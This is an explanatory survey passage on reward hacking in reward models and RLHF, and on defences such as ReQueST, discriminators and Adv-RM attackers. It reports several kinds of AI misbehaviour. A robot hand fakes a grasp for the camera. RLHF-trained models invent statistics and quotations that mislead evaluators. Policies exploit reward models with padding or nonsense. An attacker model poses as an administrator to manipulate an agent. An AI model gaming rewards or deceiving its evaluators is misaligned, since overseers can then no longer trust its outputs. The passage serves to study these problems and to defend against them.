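Singh's robot had to reach a false success before anyone could label it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that avoids this by generating hypothetical behaviour and asking people about it before training an agent based on their answers.

ReQueST first needs a model of the world. Reddy and colleagues let a policy act at random and used the recordings to train a generative model, which estimates how likely a sequence of states and actions $\tau$ is. In environments with images, it works on a compressed description of each image. The software then searches for a sequence to show the user:

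$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \big[\,J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)\,\big]$$

The term $J(\tau)$ measures how useful a label would be, $p(\tau)$ is the likelihood under the generative model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the sequence has to be. The search uses four versions of $J$ in turn:

| What the search maximises | Purpose | Typical result in a car racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | Find behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good | The car drives down the road and makes a turn |
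| Predicted reward with its sign reversed | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
| Disagreement within a group of reward models | Get labels that are likely to change the predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Distance from behaviour already labelled | Cover what the data lack | The car stays still |

The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Four classifiers trained on these labels estimate the probability of each class, and the reward is the average of the classes' fixed values, weighted by those probabilities. In a navigation task, the values were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. If the classifiers gave a step an 80% probability of being good and a 20% probability of being unsafe, its reward was 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. After the labelling is finished, a planning agent uses the generative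 model to look for actions with high predicted reward.

In the navigation task, reward-maximising queries exposed a mistake in the reward model. An agent on a square map had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The first labels came from demonstrations that started in the lower left corner and moved up and to the right to reach the goal. States along the way were labelled neutral, and a few at the goal were labelled good. The reward model extrapolated that states past the goal in the same direction were good too, so the first reward-maximising queries were in the upper right corner. The user labelled them neutral, and after a few more rounds these queries clustered inside the goal.

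Reddy and colleagues measured the false positive rate as the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward model classified as good. In the navigation task, this rate fell until such errors were rare. Two comparison methods were limited to queries about states that a policy had visited in the training environment, and their reward models remained wrong about the area past the goal. ReQueST also learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap, while agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time.

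The starting positions in the test strongly favoured ReQueST. Training episodes began in the lower left, where a policy rarely met the trap, while test episodes began in the upper right, close to it. When Reddy and colleagues tested from the training positions instead, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. In the racing game, training and test episodes had the same starting positions, and ReQueST still did better, mainly because the comparison methods seldom left the road, so they learned little about unsafe driving. ReQueST also did better in the third environment, recognising handwritten digits, but it used no reward-maximising queries there, so that result is not evidence about reward hacking.

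It is also unclear how much the reward-maximising queries contributed. In the navigation task, leaving them out while keeping the other three kinds did not make the reward model less accurate, whereas leaving out the queries based on disagreement did. In the racing game, leaving out the reward-minimising queries caused the greatest loss. The reward-maximising queries may have overlapped with the novelty queries, which also went to the corners of the map in the navigation task. Another possible explanation is that accuracy over the whole map hardly changes when a small area is wrong, even though a policy might head straight for that area.

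Inventing behaviour has its own difficulties. In the navigation task, $\lambda$ had to be zero so that the search could jump to places the agent would not reach from its starting point. In the racing game, the search produced incomprehensible images even at high values of $\lambda$. People can't label such images, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each query from a real image and follow the generative model's predictions from there. The search also can't show people an exploit that the generative model can't represent. Collecting training data for the generative model by driving randomly may lead to unsafe states, though one generative model can serve many tasks. The users in all three environments were simulated, with labels computed from the true reward.

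### Repeated rounds of labelling for language models

Developers of language models can get material for labelling by sampling answers, without needing a model of the world. They can collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a policy on a reward model learned from people's feedback.

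The policy had 410 million parameters, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the annotators. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and the gold model chose between them. A new proxy reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, learned from these choices, and the policy then trained on its scores for 6,000 steps.

After one round, policies at a KL divergence of more than about 200 from the starting model had negative gold scores, whereas after four rounds policies at the same distance still had positive scores. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the model four times as much data, which by itself reduces overoptimisation. A reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, as many as in the first round, also kept gold scores from collapsing. Labelling the current policy's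 answers therefore helped beyond the effect of having more labels.

For most methods, the gains became small after the third round, and a gap between proxy and gold scores remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues derived a formula for periodic updates that also implies diminishing returns. The gain grows with $\log k$ over $k$ rounds, so the second round adds 0.69 units and the fourth adds 0.29. The comparison is loose because their analysis lets the policy continue from round to round, while the best method of Wolf and colleagues restarts it from the original model each round.

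When the policy was not restarted but continued from where it had stopped, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to its answers becoming less random after prolonged training. Correcting the reward model may therefore come too late for a policy that has already learned the exploit. Interpolating between the last policy and the point where its training began allowed a steady recovery on average, but not in the runs with the worst overoptimisation.

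In these experiments nobody searched for high-scoring mistakes. The comparisons covered ordinary samples from the policy, and rare exploits could easily have escaped them.

### When the person is wrong

The loop treats the human label as the truth. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state the underlying assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Random mistakes matter little with enough labels, but a policy can do much more damage with behaviour that reliably looks better than it is.

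In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot hand, trained with human feedback, that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. Asking people about the top-rated behaviour does not help in such a case, because they approve the trick and their labels reinforce the reward model's mistake.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training a language model on human approval makes people worse at judging its output. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The researchers knew the correct answers to the questions and had a full set of tests for the programs.

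They trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one that had learned from human judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from general preferences that users had expressed on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

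The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. For each task, they judged the answers that the models gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which model had produced each answer. They earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
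|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance at choosing between the two options. The last column uses only questions that both models got wrong, so the later model's mistakes were more convincing. It invented statistics and quotations that looked relevant, and argued consistently for a wrong option where the earlier model had sometimes contradicted itself. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed.

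Adding more evaluators and taking a majority vote reduces errors only if the evaluators are right more often than wrong. If three people judge independently and each accepts a wrong answer 41% of the time, the majority accepts it 37% of the time, but if each accepts it 65% of the time, the majority accepts it 72% of the time.

Later work has cast doubt on how well these results represent ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering model received only the short opening of each passage. They estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

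Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer language model and giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. The policy also reasoned step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the other changes but removed the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the proxy reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on something besides the missing passage.

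Wen's team replied that they withheld the information deliberately, because people with little time cannot check a long text either. That is true of some human labelling, but the paper presented the set-up as standard practice and did not mention the restriction. The question-answering results therefore mainly show what happens when the reward is calculated without access to the facts. The programming results are less affected, although the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

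Giving the policy and the reward model the text is the most successful remedy for this task so far, but the 72% measures the policy's accuracy, not people's ability to judge it. More time probably helps people too. The benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five readers with no time limit, though Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit in their study. The programming evaluators could run code, and they spent slightly longer on the later model's programs than on the earlier ones and wrote slightly more tests, yet they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs.

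Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe on the activations of the model trained for approval, but the probe did little better than guessing. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt.

Another option is to give the evaluator an assistant. Leike and colleagues proposed training agents to help people evaluate the next, more capable agent, then repeating the process. An assistant can also break a task into parts, write tests, criticise an answer or debate it with another model. Wen and colleagues did not test any of these aids, and noted that most earlier studies had not checked whether they help with subtle errors that mislead people.

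## Rewarding what cannot be told apart from human examples

People who judge a policy's outputs can miss a convincing mistake. They can instead do the task themselves, and the policy then gets a higher reward when a classifier, called the discriminator, classifies its outputs as human. The discriminator trains on the human examples as positives and the policy's current outputs as negatives, so nobody has to label the outputs. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, so the reward changes as the policy does.

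### How examples become a reward

Let $p_{\text{human}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{policy}}(x)$ be the densities with which people and the policy produce a behaviour $x$, and let $D(x)$ be the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that $x$ came from a person. The usual training objective, which *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) gives in a slightly different notation, is

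$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{human}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{policy}}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

A single behaviour contributes $p_{\text{human}}\log D + p_{\text{policy}}\log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives the optimal discriminator, and its log-odds serve as the reward:

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(x)}{p_{\text{human}}(x)+p_{\text{policy}}(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \log\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{human}}(x)}{p_{\text{policy}}(x)}$$

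If the human density is 0.3 and the policy's is 0.1, then $D$ is 0.75 and the reward is about 1.1. Training makes the behaviour more common, and once the densities match, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0. If the policy's density rises above the human density, the reward turns negative.

Averaged over the policy's own outputs, this reward equals minus the KL divergence of the policy from human behaviour, so an ideal discriminator would pull the policy towards human behaviour. The KL penalty in ordinary training instead keeps the policy close to its starting model, which may already produce occasional exploits.

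Some versions compute the reward differently, which can create new exploits. The formula $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so a policy can collect more reward by making the episode last longer. The formula $\log D$ is always negative, so a policy can reduce its losses by ending the episode early. The log-odds can take either sign, but they change sharply when $D$ is close to 0 or 1. For example, they rise from 4.6 to 6.9 when $D$ moves from 0.99 to 0.999. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) used a language model to search for better formulas, because the choice of formula affects how well the policy learns.

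### What happens to exploits and to good behaviour

Suppose that people who clean an office have their eyes shut 0.1% of the time, and that the robot starts out covering its camera 0.01% of the time. The optimal discriminator gives covering the camera a reward of $\log 10$, or 2.3. If the discriminator stopped training there, the robot could cover the camera all day and keep receiving 2.3. If the discriminator keeps training and the robot covers its camera 10% of the time, the reward falls to $\log 0.01$, or −4.6. Covering the camera has become a common negative example in the discriminator's training, although nobody identified it as an exploit. Because the reward changes with the robot's behaviour, this method answers the complaint of Amodei and colleagues that the reward is static, and it falls outside the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which compares fixed rewards.

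The reward also penalises good behaviour that the policy shows more often than people do. If people use the best cleaning method only 10% of the time and the robot always uses it, the reward for that method is −2.3. Human mistakes earn a positive reward until the policy makes them as often as people do. The policy therefore can't earn more by surpassing the people it imitates, and it depends on what they happened to demonstrate. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) notes that adversarial methods rely heavily on the coverage and quality of the examples, and that trying to use fewer examples makes this worse.

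Imitation can also fail when the policy is less skilled than the human. Paul Christiano gave the example of building a tower of blocks. A person stacks the blocks quickly, and the tower falls 1% of the time. The policy is clumsier, so its tower always falls when it works quickly, though it could succeed by working slowly. Under the formula above, a policy that always stacks quickly and fails gets a reward of $\log 0.01$, or −4.6. Stacking slowly never occurs in the human examples, so its reward is minus infinity, and the policy gets a higher reward by stacking quickly and failing.

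Christiano's short note *Reward engineering* suggests fixing this by having the human operator also try to fool the discriminator when doing the task. The operator would then stack slowly, because the policy can do that too. But finding a method that suits a weaker system can be harder than simply doing the task, and Christiano was unsure whether the idea could work.

### Adversarial imitation in simulators and robots

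Ho and Ermon introduced this kind of training in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), which applied it to simulated control tasks. The older approach trained a policy to predict the human's action in each recorded state. Small errors then carry the policy into states that the recordings don't cover, where it makes further errors. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), adversarial imitation was a response to this problem. The policy chooses its own actions during training, so the discriminator also scores the states that its errors lead to. The survey adds that the original method handles demonstrations badly if they contain several strategies.

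Fu and colleagues (2018) replaced full demonstrations with examples of the desired outcome, a method they called variational inverse control with events. A person supplies images of the finished task, and the policy can complete it in its own way. It doesn't have to follow human behaviour as closely, because only the result has to look right. Singh and colleagues later used such a discriminator for their robot arm.

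AGILE, which Bahdanau and colleagues published in 2018, extended the idea to instructions. Its discriminator took as input an instruction and a state of a simulated grid of coloured shapes. The positive examples were states that satisfied the instruction, and the negatives were states that the policy had reached. As the policy improved, more and more of these negatives were actually successes, so Bahdanau and colleagues ranked the negatives by the discriminator's score and dropped the highest-ranked ones from its training. This keeps real successes from being treated as failures, but a convincing false success also ranks near the top, so the rule may drop the exploits that the discriminator most needs to be trained on. Singh and colleagues dealt with the same ambiguity by asking a person about the top-ranked states.

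### Language models trained against a discriminator

Recent versions for language models usually compare two answers to the same prompt, one from the source being imitated and one from the policy. The Bradley-Terry loss trains the discriminator to score the source's answer higher. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the optimal score is still the log of the ratio of the source's density to the policy's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant makes no difference when training compares several of the policy's answers to the same prompt.

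*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest comparison of a fixed and a changing discriminator. Ye and colleagues trained small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, so the positive examples came from another language model instead of people. In one run they trained the discriminator first and then froze it. After about 300 steps the policy was hacking it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator kept training alongside the policy, they saw no sign of hacking over thousands of steps.

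Their own measurements suggest a milder version of the same problem. On the main test set, GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged 329 tokens. The 14-billion-parameter policy's answers averaged 322 tokens before training and 439 afterwards, a third longer than the teacher's. An ideal discriminator would have penalised such an easily measured difference. Ye and colleagues also considered length when choosing which saved version of each policy to evaluate. GPT-4o scored the 14-billion-parameter policy slightly above its teacher, at 52.1 against 51.7, but language-model judges tend to favour longer answers. Human annotators also preferred the trained policies, which had win rates above 50% in nearly all comparisons with the untrained models and with models trained to copy the teacher's text.

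Enlarging the discriminator from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters lowered the score of a 3-billion-parameter policy from 48.9 to 47.8. The 2016 proposal required a checker more powerful than the policy, and Wong and colleagues found that stronger judges were harder for policies to get past. But a discriminator must give the policy a useful training signal as well as recognise its answers. Ye and colleagues found that training worked less well when the policy's answers were very easy to recognise at the start, so they first trained the policy to copy the teacher's answers.

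In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov used a critic that reasons in words before it gives a verdict. The critic sees an expert's answer and the policy's answer, in either order, and picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model is both critic and policy. In the mathematics experiments, the critic received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, while the policy received 1 for fooling the critic and 0.6 for a tie.

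| Task | Measure | Best alternative without a verifier | With the critic | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | Correct answers | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, 7 billion parameters | Correct answers | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion parameters | Wins against the expert's poem | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The verifier in the last column is a program that checks the final answer. The critic comes surprisingly close to it on the puzzles. In mathematics, though, the critic has an advantage it would lack in most other tasks, because one of the two answers it compares is always the reference answer. If the policy reaches the same result, the critic has little basis for telling the two apart, so the policy is rewarded for something close to matching an answer key. The poetry result is the better test of imitating people, since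 the expert poems came from a published collection, whereas GPT-5 wrote the example solutions to the puzzles. GPT-5 also judged the poems.

### Tricks that the discriminator forgets

A discriminator whose negative examples are only the policy's latest outputs can stop penalising a trick that the policy now rarely uses. Suppose that a policy has two tricks, and experts use each of them 0.1% of the time. While the policy relies on the first trick, the discriminator learns to penalise it. The policy then switches to the second. Once it uses the first trick as rarely as the experts do, an ideal discriminator's reward for that trick is back at 0, and the policy can return to it.

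Cai and colleagues saw this cycling when they trained the critic only on current answers. After about 300 steps its reward swung violently, and eventually it declared a tie every time. This may be because a critic that can't tell the answers apart gets an average reward of 0.5 by guessing and 0.55 by declaring a tie. The policy then gets the same reward of 0.6 for every answer, so it has nothing to learn from.

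To fix this, they stored all past answers and drew half of the critic's negatives from the store. In the example, if the first trick makes up half of the stored answers, it makes up a quarter of all negatives even when the policy has stopped using it. Its ideal reward is then $\log(0.001/0.25)$, or −5.5. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 41.3% of the general mathematics problems with the store and 35.4% without it. The lower score was about the same as that of a policy that had simply learned to copy the expert answers. In poetry, the rewards of the policy and the critic still oscillated even with the store.

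Ma and colleagues added a smaller store to the method of Ye and colleagues. It held 4,096 comparisons, enough for the latest 16 steps, and supplied half of the discriminator's training examples. Average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the policy and the judge. In the run they examined most closely, the discriminator did worse than chance on new answers in one of 748 checks, down from six without the store. These results measure answer quality and stability, and Ma and colleagues did not count exploits. Even without the store, the discriminator was right about 89% of the time on average, so the policy was still far from matching the teacher's answers so well that the discriminator could only guess.

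Training a critic also takes extra time. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, each step took 15% longer than with a verifier on the puzzles and 32% longer in mathematics, and the policy needed more steps.

### Using the policy's correct answers as positives

If a program can recognise some correct answers, not all of the policy's outputs need to be labelled as negatives. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy and a reward model together on mathematics problems. At each step, the positive example is one of the policy's answers that a rule-based checker has accepted. An assistant model then rewrites that answer to reach a wrong result, and this version becomes the negative.

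The rule-based checker suits this role because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. On a test set, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted (96%) were correct. It recognised only 63% of correct answers, mainly because it could not read unusual formats, but the method needs just one accepted answer per problem. If the checker accepts none, the reward model skips the problem.

With a frozen reward model, the policy's training reward rose to nearly 1 while its accuracy fell sharply. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 38.5% before training to 24.8%. When the reward model trained along with the policy, accuracy rose to 42.7%. The frozen reward model scored 89.4% on a fixed test, and the changing one stayed at around 89.7%, so accuracy on that test cannot explain why only the frozen one failed. This agrees with what Wong and colleagues found for detectors.

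It is less clear why updating helped. The negatives were artificial mistakes instead of the policy's own exploits, so an exploit did not automatically become a negative example as it does with a discriminator. The practical benefit was also small, since training on the rule-based checker's verdicts alone gave 42.2%, only half a point less. Without such a checker, the method has no source of positive examples.

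### Irrelevant differences

The discriminator can use any difference between the two sets of examples to separate them. Suppose people recorded their demonstrations in the morning and the robot trains in the afternoon. The discriminator can then identify every image from the robot by brightness alone, so success and failure both earn a low reward and the policy learns little about the task. If the robot can reach the light switch, it may learn to change the lighting instead.

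Zolna and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, identified this as a serious weakness of discriminators that work from images. They constrained the discriminator to do no better than chance on frames from the start of each episode, before the human or robot has started, because any difference between those frames must be irrelevant to the task. This improved learning on simulated manipulation tasks. The constraint stops the discriminator from relying on differences in lighting or background, but not on differences that appear only once the task is under way, such as the jerkiness of an arm under human control.

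Text has no equally obvious set of neutral examples. Cai and colleagues compared the oscillation in their poetry experiment to the behaviour of image discriminators that overfit to temporary artefacts. Their critic produces written explanations of its verdicts, but they could not extract a stable standard from these explanations, and the critic's preferences could change greatly between stages of training.

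### Copies that look original

Christiano raised a different objection, which applies even if the discriminator looks only at relevant features. Suppose the task is to draw an original picture. A person draws something new, while the policy modifies an existing picture. The policy needs to look at only one picture to make the copy, but the discriminator may have to compare the copy with every existing picture to detect it. If the discriminator can't do that, it gives the copy the same reward as an original.

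The formula for the optimal discriminator leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that the discriminator can compute the true ratio of densities. A person asked for original work would almost never produce that particular copy, so the ratio is tiny and the ideal reward is very low. Showing the discriminator more copies as negatives does not help if it has no way to recognise the next one. Christiano's argument holds even if the overseer is smarter than the policy, because the policy still has information about how it made the picture.

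If the policy looked up an image while drawing, the software can show that image to an evaluator who judges the picture directly. This fails if the policy memorised the image during training, because there is no lookup to show. Christiano suggested training the policy to explain its work and point out similarities to existing images, but an honest explanation would sometimes lower its reward.

Even a perfect record of the policy's work is little use to a discriminator. The human examples have no such record, so its presence would reveal which picture came from the policy. Christiano concluded that plagiarism is harder to prevent with a discriminator than with direct evaluation. He suggested looking for other ways to train imitators, but knew of none that would scale to general behaviour.

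The poetry experiment has the same limitation. The critic saw the finished poems without the policy's reasoning, and Cai and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge each poem's literary quality and how well it followed the prompt. Neither check would reliably catch a poem adapted from one the policy had memorised.

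## Training an attacker and retraining the reward model on what it finds

A discriminator learns to penalise an exploit only after the policy has started to produce it. An attacker is a model that developers train on purpose to find exploits, so it can turn them up before any policy trains on the reward. This comes closer to the search that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built such an attacker at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology. Their method, Adv-RM, is a loop:

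1. Train an attacker to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low.
2. Keep only the clearest cases.
3. Pair each of them with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, mark the attack as the rejected answer, and add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data.
4. Train a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged data, and attack that one.

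They went round the loop twice. After the second round, the attack procedure no longer worked.

### The attacker's reward

The attacker is a language model that learns by reinforcement learning, like the policy. It starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Let $R_1$ be the target's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $R_2$ the second model's score, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's answers to that prompt. The attacker's reward is

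$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - 25 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$ and a threshold of 0, three answers might earn the following rewards:

| Target's score | Second model's score | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 − 10 = −8.8 |
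| 0.8 | −2.0 | 0.8 + 20 = 20.8 |
| −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 − 25 = −25.5 |

Both models score the first answer well, so it is probably good. The second answer is the kind of exploit the attacker should find. The third is probably bad, but the target already gives it a low score, so it reveals no mistake. Without the threshold, the third answer would earn −0.5 + 30 = 29.5, the most of the three, and the attacker would learn to write obviously bad answers. When Bukharin and colleagues removed the threshold in a test, the share of successful attacks fell from 93% to zero.

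The large value of $\lambda$ also discourages the attacker from producing answers that both models rate highly. If the attacker earned only the difference between the scores, it would earn as much for an answer with scores of 4 and 2 as for one with scores of 1 and −1. With $\lambda = 10$, it earns −16 for the first and 11 for the second. Giving the two models equal weight cut the success rate to 16%.

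The filter keeps an attack if the target scores it above the threshold and $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting model's ordinary answers. The preferred answer in each new pair is an ordinary one that the target scored above its average for that prompt. The old reward model scores the rejected answer higher in these pairs, so they produce large losses in training.

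### What the attacks found

Bukharin and colleagues first attacked a target reward model trained on a gold model's labels. A second reward model differed from the target only in the random order of its training data. They counted an attack as successful if the target scored the answer above average while the gold model scored it near the very bottom of the range for ordinary answers. The best of four attempts succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while older attacks that replace words with synonyms or change a text's style never succeeded.

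They also trained an ordinary policy for three times as many steps as gave the best results, to see whether it would find the exploits. Only 1.3% of its answers to the test prompts met the same criterion. Most were still good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. A trained attacker therefore exposes serious mistakes that an ordinary policy might take far longer to reach.

They then attacked three leading public reward models. Four annotators judged 50 samples for each method without knowing which method had produced which answer, and two language models judged a larger set. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the answer that the reward model had scored lower.

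| Reward model | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The 24% is far below the human figure for the same reward model. Bukharin and colleagues suggest the attacks can fool language-model judges too. The scoring rule may also have contributed, because it required a judge to prefer the same answer in both orders and counted an undecided judge as a failed attack.

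Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model to answers without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model worked weakly on other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

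The attacker had only 8 billion parameters, so a checker can have the greater power that the 2016 proposal required without having greater general ability. This attacker needed an objective that rewarded it for finding the reward models' mistakes, and enough attempts to find them.

### What retraining changed, and what it cost

To see whether retraining helped, Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies on reward models of the same size. With Adv-RM, the policy stayed better than its starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, but its best performance was only slightly higher. A developer who can measure true quality and stop training at the peak would therefore gain little from Adv-RM, though the extra steps matter more when nobody can tell where the peak is.

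About 1,000 attack examples gave the best policy, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect the reward model overfits to the attacks because they are too similar to one another. Developers could also use a simpler method alongside the attacks, which adds answers to unrelated prompts as rejected examples. This method was highly competitive, though training with it was less stable.

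Training an ordinary reward model and policy took 224 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100s, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each adversarial round took another 224 GPU-hours, 192 to train an attacker and 32 to train a new reward model. With two rounds, the total was 672 GPU-hours.

Other kinds of attackers now use far more compute. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained from GPT-5.5, using roughly as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. It looks for messages that mislead complete language-model agents, not for mistakes in reward models. In one test, it posed as a trusted administrator and got an agent running a vending machine to change an item's price to 50 cents.

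### A second model in place of the human

In the 2016 proposal, a person decides whether a high score is a mistake. Bukharin and colleagues considered that too expensive and difficult, so Adv-RM uses a second reward model for this check. This works only if disagreement between the two models indicates a bad answer. The researchers tested that by comparing the attacker's measure of disagreement with the gold score.

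On attack examples, the correlation was −0.70, so answers with more disagreement were usually worse. On ordinary answers it was −0.05, which is close to zero. Both models learned from the same data, which included many answers like the ordinary ones, so the small differences between their scores on these are mostly chance. On unfamiliar answers both models extrapolate, and a large gap means that at least one of them is badly wrong. The attacker also steers towards answers that the second model scores very low, and such answers are usually bad. Part of the contrast may be statistical, since a quantity that varies little rarely correlates strongly with anything. Either way, large disagreements help in choosing attack examples, but subtracting disagreement from every reward, as some methods with several reward models do, may mostly add noise.

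The substitution trains the attacker to avoid exploits that fool both models. Suppose that both models give a bad answer a score of 2. With $\lambda = 10$, the attacker's reward is 2 − 20 = −18, while a mediocre answer with two scores of 0.1 gives it −0.9. The policy will later train on the target's score alone, so nothing discourages it from using the exploits that the attacker learned to avoid. Bukharin and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

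The second model can also be too harsh. If it gives a good answer a low score, that answer enters the data as rejected, and retraining teaches the target a new error. In about a fifth of the pairs from the attacks on the 340-billion-parameter model, human annotators did not agree that the attack was the worse answer.

People could correct such labels. At three minutes per pair, checking the 1,000 attacks from one round would take 50 hours. But the reviewers would see only the attacks produced, so they could not find the exploits that the attacker's reward had steered it away from.

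### Starting from answers of known quality

Other methods avoid the second reward model by starting from text that is already known to be good or bad. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, trained a language model on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tended to write bad answers. At each step of an answer, their software took the most likely next tokens and chose the one that maximised

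$$\hat r(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{bad}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y$ is the answer so far, including the candidate token $y_i$. The first term raises the reward model's score, and the second keeps the text fluent. The result should be a bad answer with a high score. To find good answers with low scores, they used a model trained on the normal labels and minimised the score instead. Neither search requires training an attacker against the reward model.

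They applied this to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence a reward model most. They kept the variants that the reward model ranked wrongly and retrained it on the corrected pairs. On average, the new reward models coped better with padding, repetition, odd capitals and misspellings.

The search was clearly better than random edits or prompting at finding good answers with low scores, but only about as good as those simpler methods at finding bad answers with high scores. High-scoring bad answers are the errors that a policy can exploit, so the method is weakest against reward hacking. Pathmanathan and Huang recommend using it alongside other defences.

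Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, damaged existing answers in several ways. They studied reward models together with the models that rank search results, since both assign a score to a text. Their training rule is that a damaged answer $y'$ should not score higher than the original $y$, which adds a penalty to the usual loss:

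$$L_{\text{total}} = L + w \,\max\big(0,\; \hat r(x,y') - \hat r(x,y)\big)^2$$

If the original scores 1.0 and the damaged copy scores 1.5, the penalty is $0.25w$. If the copy scores 0.8, there is no penalty. One kind of damage has a different rule, which changes the numbers that represent each token inside the model and trains the model to classify the pair correctly despite the change.

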